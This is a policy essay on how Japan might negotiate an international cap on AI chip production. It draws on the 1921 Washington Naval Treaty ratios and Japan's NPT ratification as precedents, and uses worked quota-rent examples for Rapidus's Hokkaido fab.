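Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 with a proposal to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The American, British and Japanese fleets would stay in the ratio 5:5:3. Hughes based the ratio on the ships each country already had, with partial credit for those under construction. He argued in a State Department telegram that month, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that a strict count would have put Japan nearer to 50% of the American fleet than 60%. He would not consider claims based on "general assumptions of national needs".

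Japan's naval experts wanted 70%. Hughes soon learned how firmly Tokyo held to that figure, because the Black Chamber, an American codebreaking office, was reading the delegation's cables. On 28 November it intercepted instructions that ranked the outcomes Tokyo could accept (Markle 1985, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*). The delegation should try for 70% and then for 65%. Failing that, it could take 60% if Japan kept the new battleship Mutsu and the powers froze or reduced their Pacific fortifications. Tokyo wanted to avoid 60% without those conditions if possible.

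Japan got 60%, the *Mutsu* and the freeze, which was one step above its minimum. The NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) credits the decrypts with helping to push Japan down to its lowest position. Markle thinks the decrypts mostly confirmed a plan Hughes already had. This seems closer to the truth, because Hughes had insisted on 60% since his opening speech, and his ambassador in Tokyo was reporting that the Japanese government would not back an extreme position.

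Japan's chief delegate, Navy Minister Tomosaburo Kato, suggested the freeze on fortifications. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a State Department record from 1936, quotes the minutes of a meeting on 2 December 1921. If Japan conceded 60%, Kato asked, "by what arguments could he justify it to his own people?" He said it would help if the United States stopped fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii.

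Hughes refused to include Hawaii but agreed to the rest as part of a wider settlement. Article XIX of the *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922, "The World and Japan" Database) ruled out new bases and fortifications on most American islands in the Pacific, in Hong Kong, and on Japanese islands including Formosa, now Taiwan. Washington gave up little, since it had no plans to build large bases there. Kato thought the ban very advantageous to Japan's defence, because an American fleet would have to fight far from a well-protected port.

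Kato also warned Tokyo on 1 December that a failed conference would lead to a naval race that would leave Japan with less than 60%. A Japanese official who doubts that Rapidus can keep up with TSMC could make much the same argument for a cap.

The limits held until the end of 1936, but many Japanese officers never accepted them. Failure to win a 70% ratio alienated a large part of the navy, according to the Japan Society's review of a book by the historian Sadao Asada. After Kato died in 1923, the Naval General Staff, which wanted a bigger fleet, began to fight the ministry, which wanted to honour the treaty. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty in two years. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* said that Tokyo wanted to end the ratio system and had no intention of building up its navy.

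The Washington Naval Treaty is a poor guide to a cap on chips for three reasons. Limiting battleships saved Japan money because they earn nothing, but a fab left idle by a cap still has to be paid for. A smaller American fleet also made Japan safer, whereas lower output at TSMC would leave Japanese companies short of chips. Finally, Japan had the world's third-largest navy in 1921, so a rule based on existing strength gave it 60% of the American tonnage. The same rule would give Rapidus almost nothing.

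### Six years before ratifying the nuclear treaty

Japan began lobbying over the NPT in 1966, when Washington and Moscow resumed talks on it. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* describes a Foreign Ministry list from that December. Japan wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming, and it wanted the treaty to have a limited duration and a review after some years. Moscow had blocked Japan from joining the Geneva committee that discussed the text, so Japanese diplomats worked through the committee's members. The final treaty provided for review conferences every five years, which Sweden and others had also requested.

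Japan's nuclear industry cared most about fuel and inspections. It planned to build many power stations and fuel plants in the 1970s, and its companies feared that foreign inspectors would leak their industrial secrets. When Japanese experts met American officials in November 1967, they had instructions to insist on a secure supply of uranium and on Japan's use of plutonium.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have to inspect civilian plants in Japan, but not those in the nuclear-weapon states. In 1969 Japan argued for equality with the nuclear powers, according to The Japan Times (2012). After strong American resistance, it asked instead for the same treatment as Euratom, the European nuclear community. The IAEA would largely rely on Euratom's own inspections.

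Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970, a month before it took effect. Takeda explains that the timing was useful because a country that joined later would have to sign and ratify at once. By signing early, Japan could see what terms it would get before it was bound. It said openly that it would not ratify until it was sure of inspections no worse than Euratom's.

That took most of the next six years. The IAEA drew up a model inspection agreement in 1971, and Euratom signed one based on it in 1973. That November the agency agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same method and with the same amount of work, if Japan set up a national system to account for nuclear material. The United States and Britain also offered to open civilian plants to inspection, although the treaty did not require it.

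By then delay was becoming risky. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Wilson Center, 1975), an internal Foreign Ministry paper, notes that Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States. Since 1971 the American supply contracts had allowed Washington to stop deliveries that conflicted with its treaty duties. The paper also recommended that Japan ratify in time to take part in the review conference of May 1975. Prime Minister Takeo Miki announced in January 1975 that he would go ahead, but opponents in his party held the treaty up for another year. Japan ratified it on 8 June 1976.

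Some Japanese diplomats had wanted to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and use the possibility of a Japanese bomb as leverage. The 1975 paper rejected this because nobody would believe the threat. Japan had renounced nuclear weapons, and its neighbours would never have tolerated them. A threat to keep building a fab in Hokkaido is much easier to believe, because Japan is already building one.

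The bigger difference is that the NPT required Japan to give up a weapon it had already decided not to build, and let it keep the civilian industry it wanted. A fabrication cap would restrict the industry itself, as if the NPT had limited the number of nuclear power stations. Japan could much more easily accept a ban on dangerous training runs that left fabs alone, which would be the nearest equivalent to the NPT.

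The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a severe base-period rule. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, as Japan's disarmament delegation explains. Japan accepted permanent exclusion from that group in return for nuclear fuel and fair inspections. It might therefore tolerate an unequal rule on chips if it could still get what it needed. However, Japan took six years to ratify the treaty after signing it, and supporters of a chip cap are unlikely to wait that long.

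### Leaving room for Hokkaido

The easiest term for Japan to win would be a cap that covers only AI accelerators and leaves all other 2 nm chips unrestricted, since the MIRI draft already works this way. This would suit Rapidus, which now plans to make standard chips first, but only if Japan also won the right to buy equipment for making exempt chips. In exchange, Japan could allow permanent inspectors at the Rapidus plant in Chitose to check that it was not making accelerators.

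METI hopes that Japanese robots will carry powerful processors, which an agreement might well count as AI chips. Scher and colleagues would ban any group of chips outside monitored sites with more combined computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s. If each robot had a processor a tenth as powerful as an H100, an unmonitored factory with 161 robots would break that limit. Japan would want to exempt processors built into machines, provided that nobody could easily remove them and link them together for training.

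Credit for capacity under construction would be worth more to Rapidus, and the naval talks offer a precedent. Hughes's experts counted unfinished ships by how much of the work was done. If everything under construction in the earlier invented example were half finished, Rapidus would count as 15,500 wafers per month and the incumbents as 62,500. Under the cap of 50,000, Rapidus's quota would then be about 9,900, compared with 5,400 if only installed machines counted and 12,500 with full credit. Partial credit is also easier to defend than full credit, because a company gains little by pouring foundations just before the count.

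A reserved share for new entrants would avoid the argument over half-built fabs. The European Union's carbon market sets aside some free allowances for new factories. If negotiators reserved 10% of the cap and Rapidus were the only newcomer, it would get 5,000 wafers per month, and the incumbents would know in advance that they could lose no more than that. A reserve would also still be useful to Rapidus if its Hokkaido fab were delayed further, whereas credit for construction would not help much if inspectors visited in a year when the company had paused installing machines in order to fix its memory cells.

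Tokyo would probably also ask for an expiry date or a regular review, as it did in 1966. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades, so they would resist an early expiry. A review of the shares alone should be easier to get, because it would leave the world total unchanged. Under a binding cap, though, each producer makes as much as its quota allows, so a review based on recent output would reproduce the old shares. Rapidus would gain only if the review measured something else, such as working capacity or orders it had to turn away.

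Time limits do not always last, either. Japan wanted an NPT of limited duration and got one, but in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

### A vote, computing power and machines

A vote in the governing body would protect Japan against later changes, such as a lower cap or a wider definition of AI chips, but it would be hard to get. Scher and colleagues want few countries to have a say over amendments so that the agreement can adapt quickly, and Beijing would probably see Japan as a second American vote. Japan had a direct say in 1921, when Kato settled the main terms with Hughes and Arthur Balfour, the British delegate. The NPT is a more encouraging precedent for a country without a seat, since Japan got reviews and fair inspections by lobbying others. Tokyo might settle for a vote on decisions about its own fabs and equipment, or for rights written into the text that the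 Council could not remove without Japan's consent.

Japan could be offered assured access to computing power, the modern counterpart of the enriched uranium it bought from the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest giving members of an agreement access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Japan would benefit because it imports its most advanced accelerators, which a cap would make scarcer, and Washington would give up little by making the promise. The promise would do less for Japan's autonomy, however, since a supplier who promises chips to members can also withhold them, as the American uranium contracts showed. Tokyo should therefore prefer chips already installed in Japan to remote access or a promise of future deliveries, though it would still have to replace those chips every few years.

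Protection for equipment sales would help companies that are profitable today. Japan could ask for automatic approval of replacement machines and spare parts, and for the same limits on American and Dutch toolmakers, much as it sought common limits in 2023. Servicing would matter more under a cap, because fabs that could not expand would keep their old machines longer. Compensation for lost sales would be harder to arrange, because toolmakers would have to show which orders they lost because of the cap, and some customers would have cancelled anyway.

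Japan's leverage is greatest on equipment terms, because inspectors would need its companies' delivery and maintenance records to find out what each fab can produce. The Netherlands and the United States also want such terms for their own toolmakers. Japan has no such allies among the established producers in seeking a reserved quota for Rapidus.

Going by the NPT, Japan might also ask for inspections no stricter than those in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Rapidus and IBM would worry about inspectors learning process secrets, just as nuclear companies did. METI could keep a national register of wafers and machines, which international inspectors would check, as they do with Japan's records of nuclear material.

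### Why a small quota could beat an open market

A cap makes chips scarcer, so their price rises. Whoever holds the right to produce them earns the difference between this price and the lowest price that would have brought the same chips to market. Economists call this extra income quota rent.

Japan has accepted a cap at Washington's request before. In 1981 it began limiting its car exports to the United States, initially to 1.68 million a year. American buyers paid more for each car, and Japanese carmakers kept much of the increase.

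How far prices rise depends on how easily buyers can do without the product. Suppose a 1% rise in the price of AI chips reduces purchases by only 0.5%, an elasticity of 0.5. If a cap holds output at 70% of what buyers would otherwise take, and elasticity stays constant, then:

new price / old price = 0.7^(−1/0.5) ≈ 2.04

The price roughly doubles. Suppose also that an AI wafer sells for ¥3 million in an open market and ¥6 million under the cap, and that Rapidus spends ¥1.5 million on materials, wages and power for each one. These figures are invented, but they show how the trade-off works:

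| Case | AI wafers per month | Margin per wafer | Yearly margin before the cost of the fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market, few customers | 8,000 | ¥1.5 million | ¥144 billion |
| Open market, full fab | 25,000 | ¥1.5 million | ¥450 billion |
| Cap, with a quota for Rapidus | 5,400 | ¥4.5 million | about ¥292 billion |

Under the quota, Rapidus would earn twice as much as a struggling fab would in an open market, while making about two-thirds as many wafers. To do better in open competition, it would have to sell more than 16,200 AI wafers per month. If the fab costs ¥320 billion a year, as in the earlier estimate, earnings from the quota would fall about ¥28 billion short. Rapidus could cover the shortfall by making about 1,600 wafers per month of other chips at the ordinary margin, and it would have capacity for 19,600.

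Rapidus might not collect the rent, though. If an international body auctioned the allowances, it would receive the money. If chip designers held them, Nvidia could make foundries compete for its orders and keep most of the gain. HBM and packaging suppliers would also want a share. Japan would therefore want fabs to hold the allowances, or METI to distribute them, as its predecessor did with the car quotas.

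It also matters whether a company can sell its quota. If it can, Rapidus could earn money even if it never got its memory cells to work, because TSMC would pay for the right to make more chips. A finance ministry might like that income, but Japan would have spent trillions of yen on a fab and be no better protected against losing Taiwan's supply. Tokyo could preserve some of the security benefit by requiring the buyer to make the chips in Kumamoto.

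Japan also buys AI chips, and its buyers would pay the higher price. If they took 4% of the capped supply in this example, or 2,000 wafers per month, they would pay an extra ¥72 billion a year. They would also go without any chips the cap kept off the market. Japan could still gain overall if Rapidus had a quota, because Rapidus would earn about ¥148 billion more than it would as a struggling fab in an open market. Without a quota, Japan would bear the higher chip costs and have no extra Rapidus income to offset them.

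### Other latecomers would ask too

Any exemption for Rapidus would encourage others to ask for one. European governments and India also want to expand their chip industries, and Chinese companies could claim exemptions for far more new capacity than Japan could. Washington would be very unlikely to accept a rule that helped China far more than it helped Rapidus.

In the naval negotiations of 1921, an exemption for Japan slightly raised the limits for all three major powers. Japan kept the battleship Mutsu, and in return the United States kept two more new battleships and Britain was allowed to build two, though both had to scrap older ships. Hughes had proposed eventual limits of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 for Japan. The treaty raised these to 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000, which added 65,000 tons to the combined ceiling, including 15,000 for Japan.

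With chips, such claims might reduce the incumbents' quota. Suppose three more latecomers, each with 25,000 wafers per month installed or under construction, got the same full credit as Rapidus in the earlier example. Under a cap of 50,000, the incumbents' quota would fall from 37,500 to about 21,400, and Rapidus's from 12,500 to about 7,100. The incumbents would then press for a higher cap, and the agreement would start to lose its purpose.

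The best way to make room for newcomers is to reserve a fixed share of the ceiling for them. If the reserve is 10% of a total of 50,000 wafers per month, incumbents keep 45,000 however many newcomers apply, and the total does not rise. Rapidus would have to share the other 5,000 with other newcomers, so Japan would want to admit only fabs already under construction on a certain date. Japan would then have to defend that date against countries that started even later, much as incumbents would defend a base period against Japan.

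Negotiators could also offer latecomers something other than quotas. The NPT admitted no new nuclear-weapon states but offered the rest help with civilian nuclear power. That was enough for Japan but not for India, which stayed out and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A country may refuse such a substitute if it badly wants what the treaty forbids, and Japan wants its fab more than it ever wanted nuclear weapons.

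Supporters of a cap could reasonably reply that a slightly looser agreement that Japan helps monitor would be stronger than a strict one without its help. This argument supports a reserve much better than it supports an exemption that raises the cap. It also applies to few other latecomers, since hardly any supply equipment that other countries' fabs need.

### What a minister could defend

Japan could plausibly accept a cap on certain terms, because its most important needs would not require a higher one. It needs freedom to make ordinary 2 nm chips, the machines to make them, a modest reserved quota and equal treatment for its toolmakers. A minister could then tell the Diet that the fab would stay open, that it would make AI chips, and that TSMC had accepted limits too. In 1921, Kato similarly needed a visible gain to offset a ratio his own navy disliked.

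Tokyo would probably open by demanding a quota for the full 25,000 wafers per month, but that demand would be a poor guide to what it would finally sign. In the 1921 naval talks, it publicly demanded 70% of American tonnage while its private instructions allowed for 60%. It later sought equality with the nuclear powers before settling for equality with Europe.

But we can't tell from two acceptances, the later one fifty years ago, how often Japan would refuse. A negotiation could also fail over a single term, such as a Chinese veto over machines for Hokkaido. If Tokyo accepted a fixed share and Rapidus soon outgrew it, the company and its supporters in METI would have a reason to press for withdrawal, as the naval staff did.
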